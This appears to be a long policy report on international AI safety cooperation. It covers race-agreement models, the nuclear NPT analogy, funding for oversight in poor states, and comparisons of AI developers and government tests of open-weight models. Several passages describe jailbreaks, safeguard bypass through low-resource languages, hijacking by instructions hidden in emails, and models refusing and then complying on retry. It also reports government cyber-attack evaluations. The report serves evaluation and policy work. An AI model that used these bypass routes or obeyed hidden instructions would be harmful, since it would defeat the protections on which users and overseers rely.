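The leader and the laggard both have a reason to agree only when the gap is 2. If the gap is 1, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is 3 or more, the leader is too confident to pay for the laggard's restraint.

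The gap must fall in this middle range when the final prize is large and ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind stops without any agreement. Lowering the final stakes does not necessarily make agreement easier. In the worked case, if the loser loses 1 per period instead of 4, the laggard will accept an agreement at any gap, but the leader no longer fears the race enough to offer one.

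Giving the laggard money can fail where giving it technology works, because the laggard falls further behind while it accepts the payments. Suppose the gap is 2 and the laggard would give up racing if the gap reached 5 (an invented figure). If the leader has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery each period, the gap reaches 5 after about seven and a half periods on average. The leader can then stop paying, since the laggard is no longer a threat.

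The laggard can foresee this, so it has a reason to start racing again before the gap reaches 5. The leader, expecting that, has a reason to stop paying even earlier, and this reasoning may repeat until neither side will sign the agreement. A single large payment at the start is no better, because the laggard could take the money and continue its research. Sharing technology keeps the gap at 2, so the laggard can still punish a leader that breaks its promise.

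This failure is most likely when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the final breakthrough is far off. When discoveries are slow, payments may continue long enough to satisfy the laggard. Stafford and Trager also find cases where cash works and sharing technology does not.

An agreement to share discoveries can sometimes hold without perfect inspection. If the laggard can do research in secret, the cost of that research and the risk that an accident will expose it may still deter the laggard from cheating. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree that it will share one at fixed intervals. But that agreement may collapse if the leader happens to have found nothing when a discovery is due, because the laggard cannot tell whether the leader is holding back.

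Both sides must also agree on how far apart they are, which is a harder condition to meet. In the worked case, misjudging the gap by one discovery in either direction is enough to prevent an agreement. Real research doesn't come in equal units, and each side has a reason to exaggerate its progress during negotiations. The model also assumes that technology the leader has tested is safe for the laggard to use, which is doubtful if the laggard uses it for a different purpose.

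### Civilian nuclear aid and the bomb

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, is the closest real example of such a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and all members promised to help one another use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The American and Soviet negotiators at first focused on banning the spread of weapons. Other countries, several of them capable of building a bomb within about a decade, objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else, and demanded something in return.

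Stafford and Trager think this case fits their middle range. The most advanced non-nuclear countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers, while most others were far enough from one to find help with nuclear energy attractive. They acknowledge the historian Dane Swango's objection that the United States did not regard the treaty as a commitment to provide such help and continued to share technology with some countries outside it. Even if Swango is right about American intentions, the promise of help mattered to the governments that had to give up the weapons.

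Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) argues that civilian nuclear aid has spread the ability to build nuclear weapons. It examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between countries from 1950 to 2000, and finds that countries that received such aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and to acquire weapons, especially if they also faced military threats. Reactors and training give a country experts, equipment and nuclear material, which make a later weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

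Part of this link may exist because governments that already want a bomb have an extra reason to ask for a reactor, and so may be more likely to receive aid. Fuhrmann also found that countries that joined the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme, so the treaty may have lowered the risk of proliferation while the aid raised it.

In reply to Fuhrmann's argument, Stafford and Trager cite a 2020 finding by Rebecca Gibbons that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some countries to join the NPT. After India's explosion, most major suppliers would help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Alliances and security guarantees explain some of that restraint, so it is not all due to the treaty.

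Fuhrmann could be right about the effect of aid even if the whole bargain reduced the number of nuclear powers. Suppose, as an invented example, that without aid or a treaty 20 countries could build a bomb and 30 per cent of them would, making six nuclear powers. If aid doubled the number of capable countries to 40 but the treaty cut the share that built bombs to 10 per cent, there would be four. In this example, the bargain reduces the number of nuclear powers only if it cuts that share by more than half.

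The ability that worries Fuhrmann also helps make the agreement in Stafford and Trager's model self-enforcing, because the leader has a reason to keep its promises if the laggard can return to the race. Suppliers can reduce the danger by selling reactor fuel and taking it back after use, instead of helping a country build plants that could also make material for bombs. The country still gets electricity and safety advice, but it has less leverage if the suppliers stop delivering fuel.

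## Helping states that lack the means to oversee AI

Some countries that received civilian nuclear aid might have used it to build a bomb. Helping most states oversee AI is unlikely to strengthen a rival in a comparable way, because no company on their territory trains frontier models. It is less clear that the help would make other countries safer. The Next Web (2026) reports a warning from the United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI that poorer nations may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on. Whether this endangers other countries depends on which of these tasks a state is failing to do.

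### What these states add to everyone's safety

| Task | Who suffers if one state fails |
|---|---|
| Enforcing rules on companies and data centres | Potentially everyone, if the state has enough computing power to train or run a dangerous model; otherwise mainly its own citizens |
| Reporting incidents | Other countries, if none of them has seen the same failure |
| Defending networks | Mainly the state itself, although attackers can use its computers against others |
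| Investigating misuse | Often people abroad, because criminals can choose where to work |

Enforcement comes closest to a weakest-link good. If every state but one inspected large training runs, a developer could avoid inspection by using computers in that state. How many states could become such a haven depends on what counts as a large run. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to regulate any model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The proposed limits differ by a factor of 10,000. The next table shows how quickly a data centre with 1,000 AI chips would reach four of these limits, assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

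| Proposed limit, in operations | Time to reach it with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ | 4 weeks |
| 10²⁵ | 9½ months |

At the lowest limit, nearly every state would need inspectors, because a single chip could reach it in about a month. The highest limit, which the European Union's AI Act uses to identify models with "systemic risk", would mainly affect states with large data centres. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability. Scholefield and colleagues note that the limits would therefore need regular revision, and lower limits would bring in more states. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so even a small data centre could host an open-weight model for criminals.

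Reporting AI incidents differs from reporting outbreaks because the same few models run in most countries. If one state misses a fault, another may well find it, so reporting is close to a best-shot good.

Language is an exception. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarizes the scientific panel's finding that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages, which have little text for training. An attacker anywhere could translate a request into such a language, so a model's safeguards may be only as strong as they are in the language where they are weakest. Speakers of that language are best placed to find the weakness. Their government may be the only one with much reason to pay them to look for it, though the developer would still have to fix it.

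A state that cannot defend its networks mostly puts its own hospitals and banks at risk. Weak policing does more harm abroad, since a gang that uses AI for fraud can work from one country and rob people in another. The victims' banks can block suspicious payments, another version of Brooks's inner wall, but they will not catch every fraudulent one.

All four tasks need people with the authority and skill to do them. At the February 2026 AI summit in India, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that rules have no effect without an agency to enforce them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

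### What the United Nations has proposed

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for ways to pay for AI capacity building. The resulting UN report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help the least prepared countries acquire a "minimum irreducible capacity" of skills, computing power, data and models, develop a national AI strategy, and take part in international work on AI.

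Governments and foundations would provide most of the money voluntarily. The report also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of relevant transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions, so many of the largest platforms would have to take part.

UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that Guterres asked for the full $3 billion at the India summit. Five months later, the fund was still a proposal. In *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), South Centre, an organization of developing countries, called for governments to establish it.

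This is a poor time to raise money. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to find the funds. Franczak and Abrar (2026) report in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* that Guterres warned in January of the UN's "imminent financial collapse", and that development aid has fallen sharply.

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the summit ended with a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants wanted stronger institutions for managing AI risks, and regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Xinhua's report mentions no pledges of money.

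A smaller UN-supported scheme, the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, is already running, and 14 countries had nominated institutions to it by February 2026. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) gives results for a training programme run by a Saudi member, which aims to teach 25,000 women about AI in three years. In the first year 29,000 registered and 6,000, from 86 countries, finished the 26-hour course and received a Microsoft certificate. The organizers report a completion rate of 89 per cent, which must exclude most of the women who registered. The course may be a good introduction to AI, but it does not teach the skills needed to inspect a data centre.

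### China's organization and the network of institutes

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Eight more joined soon afterwards. Members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kenya and South Africa. The organization operates outside the UN system, although one of its stated aims is to support the UN's work (Caixin Global, 2026).

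WAICO's first priority is capacity building through training, joint research and technical co-operation. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standard-setting, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) that WAICO was still settling its leadership in August, so it has no results to judge. At the same conference, China offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). SESEC considers it an open question whether members will help shape WAICO's standards or adopt China's.

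The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the main group concerned with testing AI systems. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its co-ordinator. Its members are institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

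In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice. The guidance covers choosing tests, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full abilities, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AISI. The French institute separately published advice for evaluators who are short of money, computing power or staff. It recommends that they first ask which decision a test would inform, then start with light tests and go further only if the results justify it.

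Such guidance helps a poor state only if the state has somebody to apply it. Kenya is the network's only developing country and its only member that also belongs to WAICO. Almost all the governments that need help with testing are therefore outside the network, whose institutes are the best at it, and some of them have joined WAICO. National interests may keep the two organizations apart, since NIST (2026), which houses the US institute, writes that the institute will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

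### The World Bank and the India summit

Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice-president for digital and AI, told the India summit that developing countries need help early, so that they can build safety into AI systems before using them widely. Kim described exercises in which large technology companies attack a system to find its weaknesses, teaching a country's staff how to defend it. These exercises would help with network defence, but Kim gave no budget for them.

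Other offers at the summit were mostly for training. India already funds about 10,000 training places a year for foreign officials, some of them in AI, and plans to add more AI courses.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, offered something closer to oversight. Its head, Mathias Cormann, described a catalogue of open-source safety tools and a common format for incident reports, which might eventually lead to an international response centre. Even a state with no technical staff could use a common format to pass on a report that specialists elsewhere would understand.

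### How much of the money would pay for oversight

The next table sorts the programmes by their main purpose. Access means helping people use or build AI, while oversight means helping a state test systems, enforce rules and respond to failures.

| Programme | Members | Size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | Not yet established | $1–3 billion proposed | Access |
| UN-supported network of centres | 14 countries by February 2026 | 6,000 women trained by one member in a year | Access |
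| WAICO | 37 countries | No published budget found | Access |
| China's training offer | Open to developing countries | 5,000 places | Access |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the European Union | Meetings and guidance | Oversight |
| World Bank safety support | Developing countries | No amount announced | Both |

A reasonable guess is that 5 to 15 per cent of the proposed Global Fund would go to oversight, or $150 million to $450 million of a $3 billion fund. The proposal does not divide the budget, but only two of the six things the fund would pay for, the national strategy and international work, are mainly about government policy. If all six received equal amounts and everything spent on those two counted as oversight, oversight would receive a third of the money. The real share would probably be much lower, because computing power costs far more than writing a strategy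 or attending meetings.

The share of training places that teach oversight is probably no higher. The network's institutes work almost entirely on evaluation, but mainly for their own governments. The Global Fund does not exist yet, so current spending on oversight in poor countries is probably well below the bottom of that range.

Programmes that widen access to AI can also build the skills to oversee it. An engineer who learns to adapt a model for local farmers also learns much of what they need to test one. The United Nations report also describes a German programme that teaches officials to assess algorithms and write rules for buying AI systems. According to the report, more than 87 per cent of graduates implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. But governments that already planned a strategy are more likely to send officials on such a course, and a country can have a strategy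 without any inspectors.

Spreading access can also create a need for oversight. A regional pool of 1,000 GPUs of the kind assumed above could reach the 10²⁴ limit in four weeks. The pool's operator could check users' identities, record how long each job runs and ask for an explanation of any that lasts more than a few days. Donors who pay for the chips could require these checks at very little extra cost.

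There are also cheaper ways to spread access. In its November 2026 brief, the scientific panel advised countries that they can adapt open-weight models using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that this lets countries avoid many AI risks. That may be true for a narrow farming or health tool, but a general chatbot built the same way would need testing, because adapting a model can weaken its safeguards.

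### Whether aid to small states misses the danger

Smaller states argue that they face risks they did little to create. At Bridgetown, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that a country unable to understand and regulate AI cannot protect its people, according to Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). At the India summit, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, acknowledged that small states cannot set the rules for systems built elsewhere, but said they can turn scientific findings into sound policy at home. She compared this to aviation, where regulators need research and simulations to decide how far apart aircraft should be.

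These states also want to help write international rules. Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. A government without technical staff can attend such a meeting but may struggle to judge what others propose. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59 per cent of all UN members.

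Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and an early investor in Anthropic, argued the opposing case at the India summit. He thinks the most serious danger comes from the race between leading AI laboratories to build superintelligence, and he wants that race to slow down. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose also targets the largest training runs. Institutes would audit developers and could order them to pause. An institute in a state where nobody trains models on that scale would have almost nothing to audit.

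For accidents, as opposed to misuse, this objection is largely right. Suppose that better oversight in a poor state cut the chance of a serious AI failure there from 40 to 20 per cent, but that only one such failure in 1,000 became a global disaster. The risk of global disaster would fall by 0.02 percentage points. In the earlier example, one unit of effort at the leading developer reduced that risk by one percentage point, 50 times as much.

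That comparison would settle the question only if the same money could buy either improvement. Leading developers can pay for their own safety work, so aid to a poor state doesn't have to take money from it. Because aid budgets are falling, the money is more likely to come from other aid, possibly including disease surveillance.

The objection is weaker when the risk is misuse. Havens for criminals and weak safeguards in neglected languages can harm people in rich countries, and work at the leading laboratories would only partly fix these problems. But a donor worried about havens should look first at how much computing power a state has and who is using it. A middle-income country with large foreign-owned data centres may deserve attention before a much poorer one with none.

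Small states may contribute most by putting pressure on others. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* quotes a Finnish minister's view that Bridgetown responded to the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call for control of frontier models. However, the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including every country gives the Global Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

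Even a well-staffed regulator would depend on others for information. Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* quotes the scientific panel's finding that government experts mostly receive whatever test data developers choose to share. A small state alone has little power to demand more, but a group of states that shared a large market might have enough.

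The smaller states' fairness argument does not depend on any of this. If rich countries' companies expose poorer countries to harm, there is a case for rich countries paying for protection even when they get nothing back. Donors should then compare this spending with other aid by how much it helps the recipient, and should not justify it as self-defence.

### A minimum package for one state

An oversight unit of about 12 people could cover all four tasks. Three would enforce rules and inspect data centres, two would handle incident reports, three would test models, two would work with the people who defend government networks, and two would help the police. The costs below are rough estimates for a low-income country and don't come from any existing programme.

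| Item | One-off cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve staff at $40,000 each | | $480,000 |
| Two foreign advisers for two years | $800,000 | |
| Safety tests in local languages | $150,000 | $50,000 |
| Secure computers and an incident database | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Rented computing power and access to models | | $100,000 |
| Training and joint exercises | | $120,000 |
| Total | $1,150,000 | $800,000 |

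The package would cost $5.15 million per state over five years, or $7.55 million if skilled staff cost twice as much. The UN counts 92 members as vulnerable because they are least developed countries, landlocked developing countries or small island states. Giving all of them the package would cost about $474 million over five years, or 16 per cent of a $3 billion Global Fund. That is slightly more than the top of the estimated range for oversight, so a $3 billion fund could afford the package without giving up most of its plans for access. A $1 billion fund would have to spend nearly half its money on it.

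The donor need not pay for everything. Under the schedule suggested earlier, it would cover all the running costs for the first two years, then 75, 50 and 25 per cent over the next three. Over the five years it would pay $3.95 million and the recipient $1.2 million. After that, the recipient would have to find $800,000 a year, and its willingness to do so would be the main test of whether it wants the unit. If that is unrealistic, the donor should plan a smaller unit or a longer commitment from the start.

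Neighbouring states can save money by sharing the specialist work. If ten states with a common language shared the three model testers, the foreign advisers, the language tests and the rented computing power, the five-year cost would fall to about $3.1 million each. Each state would keep its own inspectors and police liaison staff, because those jobs require legal powers. Sharing would especially suit small islands, some of which could not afford to recruit three model testers on their own.

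When a state is starting from almost nothing, a donor does better to provide advisers and tests directly than to give money for them. Staff salaries should come through the government's own budget, so that the posts are less likely to disappear when the donor leaves. The donor can also save money by using the network's guidance and the OECD's free tools instead of commissioning new ones.

Before the money arrives, the donor and the recipient could stage a mock incident, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions in the local language, and time how long officials take to notice it, test it and alert the developer. Repeating the exercise each year with a different fault would show whether the unit was improving, which the number of people trained would not. A state with large data centres would also need to show that it knew who was renting the chips, and would probably need several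 more inspectors than this package includes.

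## Helping AI developers that fall short of safety standards

A government's oversight unit can find a fault in an AI model, but only the developer can fix it. Some developers are much more careful about fixing faults than others, and the less careful ones are often rich. Z.ai, a Beijing company that has published no safety framework, was worth about $65 billion in July 2026. Such a company may not lack money, so a donor needs to know what else it lacks.

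### How far apart the developers are

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey of the companies. One of the experts was Robert Trager, who co-wrote the models of technology races described earlier. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, both with a C. Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did worse, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4 points, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

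The next table gives the range of grades in each area, from the Future of Life Institute's summary. The middle grade is the fifth best of the nine.

| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Middle grade | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | D− | F |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C− | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | D | F |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | D− | F |
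| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | D | D− |

The gap between the best and worst developers is widest in governance, where the best got a B and four failed. It is narrowest in existential safety, which includes plans for keeping control of very capable AI, because no developer did well. The leaders in safety can therefore show others how to set up a review board or publish a test result, but they have much less to teach about controlling a system more capable than its makers.

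The index partly measures openness, since ten of its 37 indicators concern what a company discloses, and a careful but secretive developer would also score badly on many of the others. The institute campaigns on AI risk and has a link to Anthropic through Jaan Tallinn, although the outside panel set the grades. The grades don't establish how safely a particular model behaves, which requires direct testing.

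### Testing open-weight models against closed ones

Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, and two governments have done so. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute, downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers and compared it with American and Chinese rivals. CAISI had already tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* used 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated computer networks. Both studies matched each open model with a closed model that performed similarly, then counted the months between their releases.

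| Open-weight model | Tested by | Skills | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | General | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | General | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 |

The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's hacking skills, which makes it less likely that rivalry with China biased the American result. The lag is also shrinking, down from the 6 to 10 months that UK AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

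In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. On 41 harder tasks involving browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average.

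Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That matters for harms it could cause, such as break-ins at badly defended companies, but not yet for those that only the best closed models could cause.

GLM-5.2's results were more mixed. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used a public "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around safeguards. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that in 2025 CAISI got DeepSeek's most secure model to answer 94 per cent of malicious prompts, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The developers and tests differ, so the two sets of results can't establish a trend.

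GLM-5.2 did well in one area, resistance to hijacking. Instructions hidden in an email or document can hijack AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on the model, and none succeeded. This resistance protects Z.ai's own customers, whereas refusing to write attack software protects strangers. The results therefore fit a company that can build safeguards but puts most effort into those that customers will pay for. Z.ai may also have wanted to serve security researchers, who write attacks to find weaknesses before criminals do.

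In its comparison, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on, but ran GLM-5.2 itself, so it could not measure any filters that Z.ai applies to its own service. The results are a fair guide to what someone with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 can do, but they may understate the safeguards on Z.ai's hosted product.

### What the laggards lack

Some of the missing safety work would cost very little. UK AISI estimates that one long run of GLM-5.2 on the simulated company network costs $46 at list prices, so ten runs would cost $460. The experts who build the network and interpret the results would cost more. If a developer employed 20 of them at $500,000 each per year, the team would cost $10 million a year. For Z.ai, that would be a real burden, at about a tenth of its 2025 revenue of $105 million, but only 0.015 per cent of its market value. Z.ai was also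 planning a second stock market listing to raise more money.

The next table sorts the main shortfalls that the index and CAISI found. The last column is a judgement from the evidence above.

| Shortfall | Developers | What seems to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| No full safety framework published | Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | Will, since five rivals' frameworks are public |
| No sign of a substantial safety team | xAI | Will |
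| Danger thresholds that don't affect releases | xAI | Will |
| Leaders who play down the risks of advanced AI | Mistral | Belief that the danger is real |
| Help with attack software and sensitive biology | Z.ai | Skill or will |
| Thresholds too vague to measure | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Partly knowledge that nobody has yet |

The last column never lists money, although it might for a small start-up outside the index. It lists information only where a developer doubts the danger and better evidence might change its mind. Most of the gaps seem to come from unwillingness rather than inability, as the earlier test for telling the two apart also suggests. Four of the nine developers haven't published a safety framework, although doing so takes hardly any capacity.

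The Chinese companies have a partial excuse for falling short. The index's reviewers criticise Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for "complete passivity" in leaving safety to government regulation. A company that treats state rules as its safety framework might change quickly if those rules changed. In that case, foreign help would be better directed at the regulators than at the companies.

### What the leaders have to give

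Leading developers and government institutes already provide a lot of free help with safety. The table rates each kind of help by how much it costs the giver, whether developers that fall short of safety standards use it, and whether it also makes their models more capable.

| Help | Main cost to the giver | Do laggards use it? | Does it add capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and testing software | Building them | Yes, selectively | Some, if developers train on the tests |
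| Training methods | Research | Yes, widely | Yes |
| Safety classifiers | Engineering | They can on hosted services | Little |
| Examples of attacks and harmful requests | Security checks | Unclear | Possibly, and they may help attackers |
| Reports of misuse and failures | Embarrassment | Anyone can read them | Little |
| Outside testing | Experts' time | Some invite it | Little |
| Money | The amount given | The rich ones don't need it | Yes, by freeing money for other work |

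Tests are the clearest case of developers using free tools selectively. The UK institute gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and OpenAI created two of the public benchmarks that CAISI used. Z.ai published its scores on coding benchmarks, where it did well, but reported no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. Giving Z.ai another free safety test would probably not lead it to report them.

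Some tests are also risky to share. CAISI keeps its biology questions and malicious hacking requests private. A developer that had the questions could test its own model properly, but it could also train the model to refuse only those questions. A donor could share half of them and keep the other half to check whether any improvement extends to questions the developer hasn't seen.

A safety classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers, makes jailbreaking much harder. Classifiers add little to what a model can do, so they are among the safer things to give a rival.

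OpenAI has been sharing more about its own failures. In September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models over the previous six months. Twelve days later it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for arguing, with evidence, that a training run is safe enough to continue. Competitors can copy both documents without asking, and without OpenAI having to trust them. The downside for OpenAI is mostly embarrassment, which may explain why the less careful companies publish so little of this kind.

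Funding has gone to independent researchers rather than competitors. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists announced a safety research fund of more than $10 million. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in 2024 proposed global funds for safety and verification research that would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research and development. Such money would speed up the discovery of safety methods, the best-shot part of the problem, but would not make a reluctant company apply them.

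### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that a careful developer should invent safety measures and then make them so cheap and practical that reluctant competitors will use them too.

Lowering the cost of a safeguard could work better than a subsidy, as an invented example shows. A company spends $100 million a year running its models, and a classifier would add 20 per cent, or $20 million. The company doesn't install one because it expects to save only $3 million from avoiding scandals and lawsuits. A donor would have to pay it at least $17 million a year, or $170 million for ten such companies. If the leader's engineers instead cut the extra cost to 2 per cent, or $2 million, all ten would install the classifier at their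 own expense. The leader does the work once, and no company receives money that it could divert.

Some methods have already spread this way. Karnofsky mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, and constitutional AI, which trains it to follow written principles. But he acknowledges that people dispute what this proves, since both methods also make products more useful. Companies may have adopted them for that reason, and may ignore a safety measure that customers don't notice.

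Karnofsky also thinks many AI developers don't want to slow down, because they doubt the dangers or accept them, so he denies that a prisoner's dilemma is what holds them back. He says these developers would be delighted if Anthropic stopped. On this view, a company that sees no benefit in a classifier won't install one even at 2 per cent. Karnofsky doubts that AI can become low-risk without government policy, and he hopes companies will try out measures that regulators can later require.

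Karnofsky has a large personal stake in this argument, because he works for Anthropic and is married to its president. He hoped that a responsible company would attract better recruits and so push its competitors to improve, but the record since the interview is discouraging. By July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did, so in this respect the less careful companies have influenced the more careful ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it.

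Some safety researchers would share sensitive methods only with developers they consider careful. That limits the danger of helping a reckless developer, but the help goes to the companies that need it least. Cheap classifiers and incident reports avoid this problem because a leading developer can safely give them to everyone.

### Helping Chinese developers without spreading technology

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), by the American research organization RAND, draws lessons for AI from the history of locks for nuclear weapons. RAND wants the United States to help make Chinese AI safer but doubts that it can share much technology without also making that AI more powerful.

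RAND describes three ways in which sharing safety research could backfire. RLHF can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. A test of whether a model can hack could be used to train a model to hack. And research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips. RAND also worries about risk compensation, since making a system more reliable might lead China to put it into weapons while it is still imperfect.

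RAND therefore recommends discussing procedures: how to manage risks, which dangerous capabilities should count as "red lines", and how to report incidents. The United States might also learn about incident reporting from China, whose three AI regulations at the time all required some form of it. RAND also hopes such meetings would build the contacts needed for closer co-operation later.

These topics match the gaps in the index fairly well, because the Chinese companies lack published frameworks and clear governance more than technical talent. But the companies could already copy both from their competitors' websites, so explaining them again may achieve little. Meetings could be more useful for persuading Chinese regulators to require both.

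RAND argues that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up, although Chinese researchers may soon discover most American secrets anyway. Leading Chinese open-weight models are now roughly four to eight months behind, so help that saved their developers one month of work would remove between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. This is a strong reason to keep dual-use methods out of any aid, but not much of a reason to withhold a form for reporting incidents.

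The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues for the opposite approach in a commentary. It calls Chinese models' safeguards consistently weak and wants the United States to "degrade China's AI developers". CNAS hopes that holding back capability will make a failure less damaging, while aid would make failures less likely. Either could reduce the risk, but they are hard to combine because a company is unlikely to take safety advice from a government that is trying to ruin it. Damaging the company would also not recall the models it has already released.

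### Safeguards that users can remove

Much of what leading developers know about preventing misuse depends on controlling access to the model. UK AISI says developers cannot apply monitoring, classifiers or bans on abusive users everywhere once the weights are public. A downloaded copy is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but users can sometimes get round this without altering the model. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task and then did it when the testers tried again.

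Helping an open-weight developer with refusals therefore does little beyond discouraging casual users. A few other kinds of help would last longer. For example, a leading developer could share methods for leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. A determined user could still teach the model this material later, but would first have to find it and know what to do with it.

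Models could also be tested before their weights are published. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3 available on its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their findings on 23 July. Testers can therefore produce useful results in the few days when a developer could still hold back the weights. The developer would have to agree in advance to delay publication if the results were bad, and none of the Chinese companies is known to have done so.

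Rules for the companies that rent out computing power might also help. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on expensive data-centre chips that few individuals own, so many users of a large open-weight model will rent chips or pay another company to run it. A company running the model for customers could install a classifier even if the developer had not. This approach would miss criminals with their own hardware, and companies that rent out chips can't easily inspect what customers do on them.

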